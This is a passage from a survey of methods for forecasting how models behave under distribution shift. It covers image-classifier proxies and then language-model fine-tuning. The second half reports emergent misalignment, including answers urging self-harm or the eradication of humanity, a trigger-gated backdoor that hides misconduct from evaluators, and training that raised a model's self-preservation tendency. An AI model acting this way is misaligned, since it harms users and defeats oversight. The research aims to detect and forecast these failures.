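| Anisotropy (how unevenly the embeddings spread over directions) | 0.93 |
| Feature norm (length of the embeddings) | −0.91 |
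| Spectral term | −0.88 |
| Heat trace (another summary of the Laplacian's eigenvalues) | 0.84 |
| Curvature | 0.68 |

Two simple measures that need no graph did slightly better than the spectral term. Because the checkpoints come from one run, any of these correlations could reflect only training progress.

The last checkpoint, from epoch 199, was the best, with 89.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. The spectral term selected it, but so would always choosing the last checkpoint. The GeoScore selected epoch 160, which was 3.5 percentage points less accurate, and curvature alone selected epoch 60, which had 71.25% accuracy.

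*TopoGeoScore* (Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen, 2026), a later version, adds a measure of loops and separate pieces in the graphs and a measure of how much the spectral term and curvature disagree. It learns the weight of each part from source data. The weights should keep the score nearly constant under rotation of the embeddings or mild noise, and raise it when the labels or features are shuffled.

TopoGeoScore had a rank correlation of −0.945 with accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 across 21 checkpoints of one run, compared with −0.913 for the spectral term alone. Selecting by either measure gave a checkpoint with 89.75% accuracy, the same as the last checkpoint in the earlier paper.

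In a second experiment, Hazratian and colleagues found that training progress had inflated similar correlations. They trained networks to sort scientific papers by subject and tested them on papers from later years. One measure of how the embeddings connect into clusters had a correlation of 0.96 with target accuracy, but this became −0.29 after they controlled for the epoch and for held-out accuracy. For another measure, based on loops, the correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.37. They don't report the same adjustment for the −0.945 correlation on CIFAR-10.1.

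### What the extra parts of TopoGeoScore add

On CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial damage, TopoGeoScore's extra parts helped at mild levels but not at severe ones. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.956 at the mildest of five levels, compared with −0.904 for the spectral term. At the most severe level, it was −0.862, compared with −0.905. The two measures selected checkpoints with identical accuracy at every level, never more than 0.42 percentage points below the best checkpoint.

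Hazratian and colleagues also removed parts of the learning method to see which ones mattered. They conclude that requiring the score to stay unchanged under rotations and mild noise is critical, because without this requirement the accuracy of the selected checkpoint apparently fell from 92.5% to 70.5%. But 92.536% and 70.546% are exactly the accuracies of the usual selected checkpoint at the mildest and strongest levels of damage. The test pooled all five levels, so the method probably selected the same checkpoint both times, and the two figures are its accuracy at different levels.

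The two papers report conflicting results on whether the classes matter. The first reports that shuffling the labels before building the graphs destroyed or reversed the correlations, while the second reports that the correlations largely survived. If the second result is right, the measures were probably tracking a general change in the embeddings during training, since a graph built from shuffled labels mixes images of all classes.

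A test on Tiny-ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs with different classes, might have helped because the best checkpoint was from epoch 40. Selecting by the spectral term gave epoch 20, whose accuracy was within 0.52 percentage points of the best. However, Hazratian and Zia say they used the same checkpoints and computed every measure from CIFAR-10 embeddings. The spectral term should then have given epoch 199 again, because a score computed only from source data doesn't depend on the target. Either the checkpoints or the embeddings must have been different.

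The spectral term also has the opposite sign in tests on other networks. Across five versions of ConvNeXt, a more recent image network, the term's reported correlation with accuracy on damaged ImageNet photographs was 0.90, so networks with more complex graphs did better. Its correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy was also 0.90, so there is no sign that the graph added information beyond ordinary accuracy. Spectral measures also had positive correlations across six checkpoints of a fine-tuned ConvNeXt. An evaluator would need to know the sign in advance to use the score.

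### Should class clouds be simple or complex?

Chou and colleagues favour networks whose class clouds have more dimensions, while Hazratian and Zia favour simpler ones. They studied different shifts, which explains part of the disagreement. If the classes stay the same, a tight cloud leaves room for an image to change without crossing into another class. STAMP, the output-consistency score, likewise rates networks better when differences within a class are small. But new classes can depend on details that varied within the old ones, and a network that has learned to treat all dogs alike may have discarded what distinguishes their breeds.

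The best evidence for this explanation comes from Chou and colleagues, who used the same measures for both kinds of shift and found that high dimension predicted success on new classes but not on damaged photographs. However, if simpler clouds were always better for familiar classes, high dimension should have consistently predicted worse performance on the damaged photographs, and they don't report that. In the ConvNeXt results, which also involve familiar classes, more complex graphs went with higher accuracy.

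The choice of models probably matters too. An untrained network has clouds with many dimensions and poor embeddings, so the clouds can shrink during training while accuracy rises on every dataset. The 21 ResNet-18 checkpoints include early ones, whereas Chou and colleagues compared finished networks, where further shrinking may remove details that a new task needs. Both groups could therefore be right about their own comparisons.

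The two lines of work also measure different things. The graphs keep only links between near neighbours and adjust for the distances around each point, so a complex graph can come from a cloud of points with few dimensions. Anisotropy is high when a few directions contain most of the variation, which makes it closer to the opposite of the participation ratio. To separate these explanations, researchers could compute both sets of measures on the same fully trained networks and test them on new classes and damaged images.

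For now, a hospital that wants to detect pneumonia in another hospital's X-rays has little reason to choose the network with more dimensions, because the classes stay the same. It has more reason to do so if it wants to reuse the network's embeddings for a disease missing from the training labels. Neither approach applies directly to interatomic potentials, which have no classes.

### Comparing circuits across domains

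A circuit consists of the parts of a network that drive a particular answer and the connections between them. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) propose that a robust network should use similar circuits for one class in every domain, and different circuits for different classes. For example, it should use similar circuits to recognise a dog in a photograph and in a painting.

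They find the circuits as follows:

1. Freeze a network pretrained on ImageNet, insert small trainable modules called adapters after several of its later layers, and train the adapters and a new output layer on the source domains.
2. For one class in one domain, switch off each adapter unit in turn and measure how much the network's output for the correct class changes. Keep the units with the largest effects, by default 30 in each layer.
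3. Switch off each of these units again, measure the effect on the chosen units in the next layer, and link two units if the effect exceeds a threshold.

In vision transformers, the circuits also include attention heads, the parts that combine information from different areas of an image.

Each circuit is a graph. A graph kernel compares two circuits by counting small patterns that they share, and gives a similarity between 0 and 1. Let Sᵢⱼ be the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in another. With c classes, the Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) is

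CAS = (1/c) Σᵢ Sᵢᵢ − (1/(c(c − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} Sᵢⱼ.

The first term is the average similarity between circuits for the same class, and the second is the average between circuits for different classes. Suppose the dog circuits for photographs and paintings have a similarity of 0.8, the horse circuits have a similarity of 0.7, and the two dog–horse comparisons give 0.3 and 0.2. The score is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

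Banerjee and colleagues prefer circuits to embeddings because two networks can produce the same embeddings on source data by different routes. A comparison of source embeddings will miss the risk if those routes give different results on target data. But if they give the same results everywhere, a score that responds to differences between circuits can rank equally robust networks differently. This problem is similar to the rescaling objection to flatness.

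Circuits also vary with the sample of images used to find them. On PACS, circuits from different samples of one domain had an average dissimilarity of 0.096. The average between domains was 0.501, so most of the difference came from the change of domain. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes and six domains, the averages were 0.142 within a domain and 0.559 between domains.

### Circuit alignment and held-out accuracy

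Banerjee and colleagues tested CAS on 48 models, one for each combination of four network designs, four training methods and three forms of regularisation. They withheld one domain as the target, computed the score for pairs of the remaining domains, and compared it with accuracy on the target. The table shows the average rank correlation for CAS and several other measures that use only source data.

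| Measure | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Held-out accuracy | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Entropy of source predictions | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| CKA (similarity of embeddings) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Sharpness | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

CAS also did better than agreement-on-the-line (0.72 on PACS) and ATC (0.58), both of which use unlabelled target images.

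Banerjee and colleagues don't report a partial correlation between CAS and target accuracy, controlling for held-out accuracy. The published figures are still enough to set a lower limit. If the proxy's correlation with target accuracy, r_PT, is higher than that of held-out accuracy, r_ST, and both are positive, the partial correlation is at least

√((r_PT² − r_ST²)/(1 − r_ST²)),

whatever the correlation between the proxy and held-out accuracy. This gives about 0.72 for PACS and 0.62 for each of the other two datasets. The limits are approximate because the correlations are averages over several targets, but they suggest that CAS adds a substantial amount to held-out accuracy in this pool.

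The improvement matters less if the evaluator can test a few candidates directly. With the PACS cartoons as the target, testing either the top five models by CAS or the top seven by held-out accuracy would have found the best of the 48.

Part of the advantage may come from using target labels to choose settings. Banerjee and colleagues' default settings are the ones that gave the highest correlation with target accuracy, and an evaluator without target data couldn't find them this way. On PACS, the correlation ranged from 0.71 with five units per layer to 0.88 with 30. The best number of units per layer was 60 on Office-Home and 164 on DomainNet. With 40 on DomainNet, the correlation was 0.70, still higher than held-out accuracy's.

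The models may also have been unusually easy to rank. Those trained with IRM tended to have the highest scores and target accuracy, and those with ordinary training tended to have the lowest, even though IRM had no general advantage in DomainBed. CAS also ranked models well within each training method, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96, but those models still differed in design. Ranking models that share one design and have nearly equal held-out accuracy would be a harder test.

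### Dependence on several source domains

With only one source domain, the correlation between CAS and target accuracy fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. Each circuit is then compared only with itself, so the first term of the score is always 1. The second term can still show whether different classes share a circuit, but the score no longer measures whether a circuit changes between domains. CAS therefore gets much of its information from differences between source domains, which a hospital with data from a single scanner and department may not have.

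An evaluator with several labelled domains could also use leave-one-domain-out validation. Banerjee and colleagues compare CAS with ordinary held-out accuracy but not with this alternative, which was a strong predictor in Zaveri's experiments on Office-Home. Those experiments used different models, so the results aren't directly comparable.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that ranking models by CAS becomes more reliable with more domains. Let m be the difference between two models' average scores, and σ the standard deviation of that difference across domains. With M domains, the chance of ranking the two models in the wrong order is at most σ²/(Mm²). If m is 0.05 and σ is 0.1, this bound is 133% for three domains, which guarantees nothing, and it falls below 30% only with 14 or more.

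This result is about the order of the average scores. To extend it to accuracy, the proof assumes that the domains are independent draws from one distribution and that a model with higher accuracy always has a higher average score. The experiments are meant to test the second assumption, and the observed correlations support it approximately for the models and domains tested.

CAS needs labelled source images and adapter training, although the paper's abstract describes it as a prediction from the weights alone. Finding the important units in a ResNet-50 takes 6,144 runs of the network for each class and batch of images, unless the evaluator tests only a sample of the units.

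### Circuit measures that use target data

*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes two other circuit measures, both for vision transformers. Dependency Depth Bias is for choosing between models before deployment, and the Circuit Shift Score is for monitoring a model after deployment. The paper reports that they improve correlation with performance over existing proxies by an average of 13.4% and 34.1%, respectively.

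Neither measure predicts failure from a training set alone. Evaluators use Dependency Depth Bias to choose the best model for a given collection of unlabelled target data, so they must already have target inputs. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the Circuit Shift Score also needs unlabelled target data, as well as validation data from a range of shifts for calibration.

On PACS, the Circuit Shift Score had a correlation of 0.98 with target accuracy, Dependency Depth Bias 0.89, and CAS 0.91 when restricted to vision transformers. On Office-Home and DomainNet, CAS did slightly better than both. These results suggest that differences between source domains can sometimes replace target inputs, although the comparison comes from the paper that introduced CAS.

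### Measures from the weights alone

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed an earlier approach that requires neither data nor running the network. For each layer with weight matrix W, they compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW and measure how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. In many trained networks, the frequency of an eigenvalue λ falls roughly as λ^(−α) above some cutoff. One in ten of the eigenvalues above the cutoff exceeds ten times its value when α = 2, compared with one in a thousand when α = 4. Martin and Mahoney interpret a lower α, within limits, as a sign that the layer has learned patterns at many scales.

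A 2021 study reported that measures based on α, which describes the shape of the eigenvalue distribution, tracked the published test accuracy of hundreds of pretrained networks. A later analysis by the same researchers, using networks from a public contest, found that such shape measures ranked networks well when the depth was fixed but could fail when networks of different depths were combined. Measures of the size of the weights ranked the combined networks well but could fail among networks of the same depth. Both studies concerned accuracy on ordinary test data, so they don't show that α can predict performance after a distribution shift.

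## Can a language model's training data show how it will behave in new situations?

A language model's training data can give some warning of how the model will behave in new situations, but the most accurate forecasts also use results from other training runs. Language models usually learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which many developers don't disclose. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of example responses.

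The size of the pretraining set makes it hard to say which inputs are in-distribution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models and still couldn't rule out that the test questions were in the models' pretraining data. In practice, researchers often call a situation new if it differs from the fine-tuning set.

An X-ray classifier fails by giving a wrong answer, but a language model can also fail by starting to deceive its users or help with harmful requests, while remaining as knowledgeable as before. Accuracy on held-out fine-tuning examples doesn't measure this change in behavior.

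### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or called for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

The usual test has eight open-ended questions. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, meaning how far the answer avoids harmful conduct. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

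The misconduct can depend on a trigger. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes a model fine-tuned on data that contained insecure code only after a certain trigger. The model was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so an evaluator who didn't know the trigger could ask many questions and find nothing wrong.

Domingues and colleagues measured how common the effect is by fine-tuning eight models on 13 datasets. They tested eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, with about 400 items for each. For each dataset, they left out test items on the same subject as the training data. If a model shows a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, the shift is

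Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r).

A rise from 60% to 77% is therefore a shift of 0.17/0.40 = 0.43. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models. Capability is the average score on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

| Model | Shift, all eight behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
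| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

The same data affected some models strongly and Qwen3.8-27B hardly at all, so a forecast has to account for the model. Qwen3.8-27B may have been less affected because the fine-tuning method changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect its loss of capability. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with good answers, the shift was close to zero, so the harmful answers caused most of the effect. They trained each combination only once.

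The eight-question test can miss much of the change. Averaged over the eight models, insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on that test but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the shift in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more susceptible to emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and reported a correlation of 0.67 between model size and severity. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size. Whether a dataset causes misalignment can also depend on how long the model is trained on it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, and stopping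 early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance.

### Why narrow data can have broad effects

A common explanation is that the model learns a malicious persona in pretraining, and fine-tuning strengthens it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found that a "toxic persona" feature most strongly controlled emergent misalignment and could be used to predict whether a model would show it. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment.

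Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested whether models pick up a character or just learn errors. They fine-tuned two models on answers written in an evil character, and separately on incorrect advice. The evil character produced much more misalignment and barely changed scores on a general knowledge test. Incorrect advice lowered those scores but produced almost no misalignment. However, the evil answers were openly malicious, so it is less surprising that models generalized the malice than that they became misaligned after training on insecure code.

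Other researchers attribute the effect to the intent the data imply, or to the training process. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on different data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against one another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that persona explanations depend on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It instead examines whether the harmful data and the later misconduct looked similar to the model before fine-tuning.

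### Screening data with persona vectors

If fine-tuning strengthens a persona, an evaluator could check before training whether the data push the model towards it. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed such a check in 2025. Their method uses the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The evaluator generates responses that show a trait, such as evil, and responses that show its opposite. The persona vector is the average activation in the first group minus the average in the second (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

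The evaluator then gives each training example a score called the projection difference,

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where x is the prompt, y is the answer in the training data, y′ is the answer the model would give before fine-tuning, and a is the activation. Suppose the training answer has a projection of 3 on the evil vector and the model's own answer has a projection of 1. The difference is 2, so training on this example should push the model towards evil. If the model's own answer also had a projection of 3, the difference would be 0, because the example would teach the model nothing new about the trait.

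Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested this score on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful. They removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model, which made its answers substantially less evil. Projection difference often worked about as well as influence functions, an older method that uses gradients to estimate each example's effect. It took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. The paper's own method, which combines the two, worked best but took as long as influence functions.

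A related score in *DataShield* (2026) identifies examples that make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. It uses the activation at the end of the prompt, so the model doesn't have to generate its own answer. Training on the 1,000 examples with the highest scores made two models much easier to attack, while training on the 1,000 with the lowest scores kept them safe. Both results show that the scores can rank examples within a dataset, but an evaluator with an unfamiliar dataset also needs to know what score is high enough to be dangerous.

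The projection difference may also fail to predict the effect of a particular training method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that a persona direction causes emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 models, but that its role depends on the training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that, in a model with 32 billion weights, fine-tuning a small set of added weights on insecure code activated the persona, while fine-tuning all the weights on the same data did not. The projection difference is the same in both cases because it depends only on the data and the starting model.

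In another experiment in that paper, on a smaller model, steering activations away from the persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. Each condition had only one training run, but the result suggests that a persona vector doesn't always capture what the model is learning.

Two related methods need more than the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores on the same questions afterwards. This can help an evaluator who already knows which questions matter. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks several trait directions at each checkpoint, so its warnings come only after training has started.

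### Simulating the effect of fine-tuning

An evaluator can also try to imitate fine-tuning without changing the model's weights. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, average a model's activations over the training examples, multiply the average by a factor α, and add the result to the model's activations while it answers test questions. If the data contain a hidden preference, the answers may reveal it.

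They tested this on data that looked unrelated to a target, such as pandas, but changed how often the model named that target as its favourite. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target.

| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

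The forecast was close for pandas and the United Kingdom, far too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. Wang, Xu and colleagues also tried a range of values for α and used the one that gave the best result. An evaluator couldn't identify that value before training.

The method did worse at ranking four other datasets by how unsafe they would make the model. Its predicted ranking had a rank correlation of −0.6 with the actual ranking after fine-tuning, although four datasets are too few for a reliable estimate. Unexpectedly, the model gave unsafe answers slightly more often after fine-tuning on secure code (47.9%) than on insecure code (45.4%).

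Most of the fall for New York came from fine-tuning in general, since ordinary data without the hidden preference lowered the figure to 0.8%. Hunter and colleagues found a similar drift in behavior. They fine-tuned three models to show each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or risk-taking, measured the side effects on the other traits, and compared several ways of predicting them.

| Predictor | Rank correlation with side effects |
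|---|---|
| Side effects of the same fine-tuning in other models | 0.71 |
| Average side effects of training for other traits | 0.58 |
| Side effects of instructing the model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |

The second predictor ignores which trait the developer is training for, yet it did as well as instructing the model to show the trait in the two models, out of three, where this was tested. It is a useful baseline for forecasting a model's behaviour, much as held-out accuracy is for classifiers. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was largely towards the version of the model that existed before its developer trained it to be an assistant (a correlation of 0.88), so further training may undo some of the assistant training.

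Some side effects would be hard to guess from the data. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Training a model to claim that it is sentient increased its tendency towards self-preservation.

### Forecasts from reading the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), by more than ordinary fine-tuning drift. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures.

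Their forecaster combines four numbers by logistic regression:

1. How often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs.
2. How coherently the data push towards that failure, as judged by a language model that samples and searches the dataset.
3. The highest such score for any of the 16 failures.
4. How often the model chose the misaligned answer before fine-tuning.

The regression relies almost entirely on the third number, which suggests that data that strongly push a model towards any one kind of misconduct tend to cause several kinds.

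Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on the five most capable models, using datasets it hadn't seen. Its AUC was 0.801, compared with 0.653 for the best language model they asked directly. Models that forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance. The forecaster's probabilities had an average squared error of 0.134, a moderate improvement over always predicting the average failure rate. About 22% of the possible failures in the test occurred, so always predicting 22% would give an error of 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17.

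This tests the forecaster on both new models and new data, so it is stronger evidence than a test on a held-out sample of familiar runs. But the forecaster needs the results of earlier fine-tuning runs, and it predicts answers to multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues removed the examples it flagged from a real collection of conversations, models usually did better on those questions but improved little in open-ended conversations. In a separate test on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples, the forecaster's signals helped identify harmful ones that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed, so data that passes a safety filter can still push a model towards misconduct.

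### Attention patterns and unseen inputs

The methods so far predict how further training will change a model. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which rule an already trained model would apply to new inputs. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts a string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. Both accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the counting rule accepts "())(".

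All the models had at least 99% accuracy on held-out data, a clear case of underspecification. To tell them apart, Li and colleagues looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much weight each position in the text gets. In "())(", closing parentheses outnumber opening ones at the third position, which breaks the nesting rule. Some heads separated such positions from the rest on ordinary held-out strings. Models with these heads were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings, and attention patterns gave information about this behavior that the training settings did not.

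The attention heads that predicted a model's behaviour didn't always cause it. When Li and colleagues forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly, models with one type of head followed the nesting rule less, as expected, but models with another type followed it more. The same change lowered accuracy on ordinary data by only 0.6% on average, so a head's importance on familiar inputs is a poor guide to its role on new ones.

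Li and colleagues found a similar relation in 79 models that turned English statements into questions. In both experiments, they knew the two main candidate rules and had tested many models on the new inputs. Even so, some one-layer parenthesis models used an unexpected rule, judging new strings by their first symbol. No one-layer model had the telltale heads, so their absence couldn't show whether a model used this rule or counted. An evaluator of a large language model would rarely have a complete list of possible rules.

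### Predicting a score from a short trial run

*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts the benchmark score a model will reach after fine-tuning. It uses 14 features of the dataset, such as its size and share of near-duplicates, and ten features of a trial run of 100 training steps, such as how steadily the loss falls and how little it changes when the weights shift slightly. A predictor learns from earlier fine-tuning runs how these features relate to the final score.

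On 370 held-out runs of Qwen2.5-7B, the typical error on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, was 1.47 percentage points when the prediction used both the dataset features and the trial run. It was 3.50 points with the dataset features alone and 3.38 with the trial run alone, so the two sources complement each other.

TuneAhead doesn't test forecasts under a new distribution shift. MMLU may differ from the fine-tuning data, but the predictor was trained on MMLU scores from other runs in the same pool. Luo and colleagues trained new predictors on results from two other base models, and the typical errors rose to 5.02 and 3.75 points. They describe this as evidence that the framework can be reused, and say a trained predictor may need recalibration for a new model.

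Even within the main pool, the best runs were hard to pick out. Only 2.9% of runs scored above 70%, while the predictor selected 8.8%. The published figures imply that about 28% of the selected runs scored above 70%.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A model may behave well in a test of 1,000 prompts and still do something dangerous when users send it millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues forecast such failures from small samples in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimate the probability p that each prompt will cause a failure, rather than recording only whether it did. A prompt that gets a harmless answer once may have p = 0.01 and produce a harmful answer after many attempts.

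The forecast uses the ten riskiest prompts, those with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the value such that only one prompt in n has a higher probability. Jones and colleagues found that −ln(−ln Q(n)) often rises along a straight line as ln n increases, so they fit a line to these ten prompts and extend it to larger n.

Suppose Q(100) is 0.1% and Q(1,000) is 1%. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q by the same factor, here 2/3. The forecast is therefore 4.6% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 12.9% for the riskiest in 100,000.

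Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability that a model would give such instructions in response to any single prompt among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. It can still be far off for a particular model, because it extends a line fitted to only ten prompts, and the trend may not stay straight beyond them.

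These forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues state that they didn't study distribution shift. The evaluator has already measured the start of the tail that more prompts of the same kind would reach further into, but a new kind of prompt can have a different tail, and the old prompts may contain no information about it.

Suppose a model almost never fails in a trial of 1,000 English prompts. After release, one prompt in 1,000 is in another language, and the model fails on half of those. Out of 100,000 prompts, about 100 will be in that language and the model will fail on about 50 of them, but extrapolating from the English prompts can't predict these failures. The model that misbehaves only after a trigger is an extreme case, because testing more prompts without the trigger would never reveal the problem.
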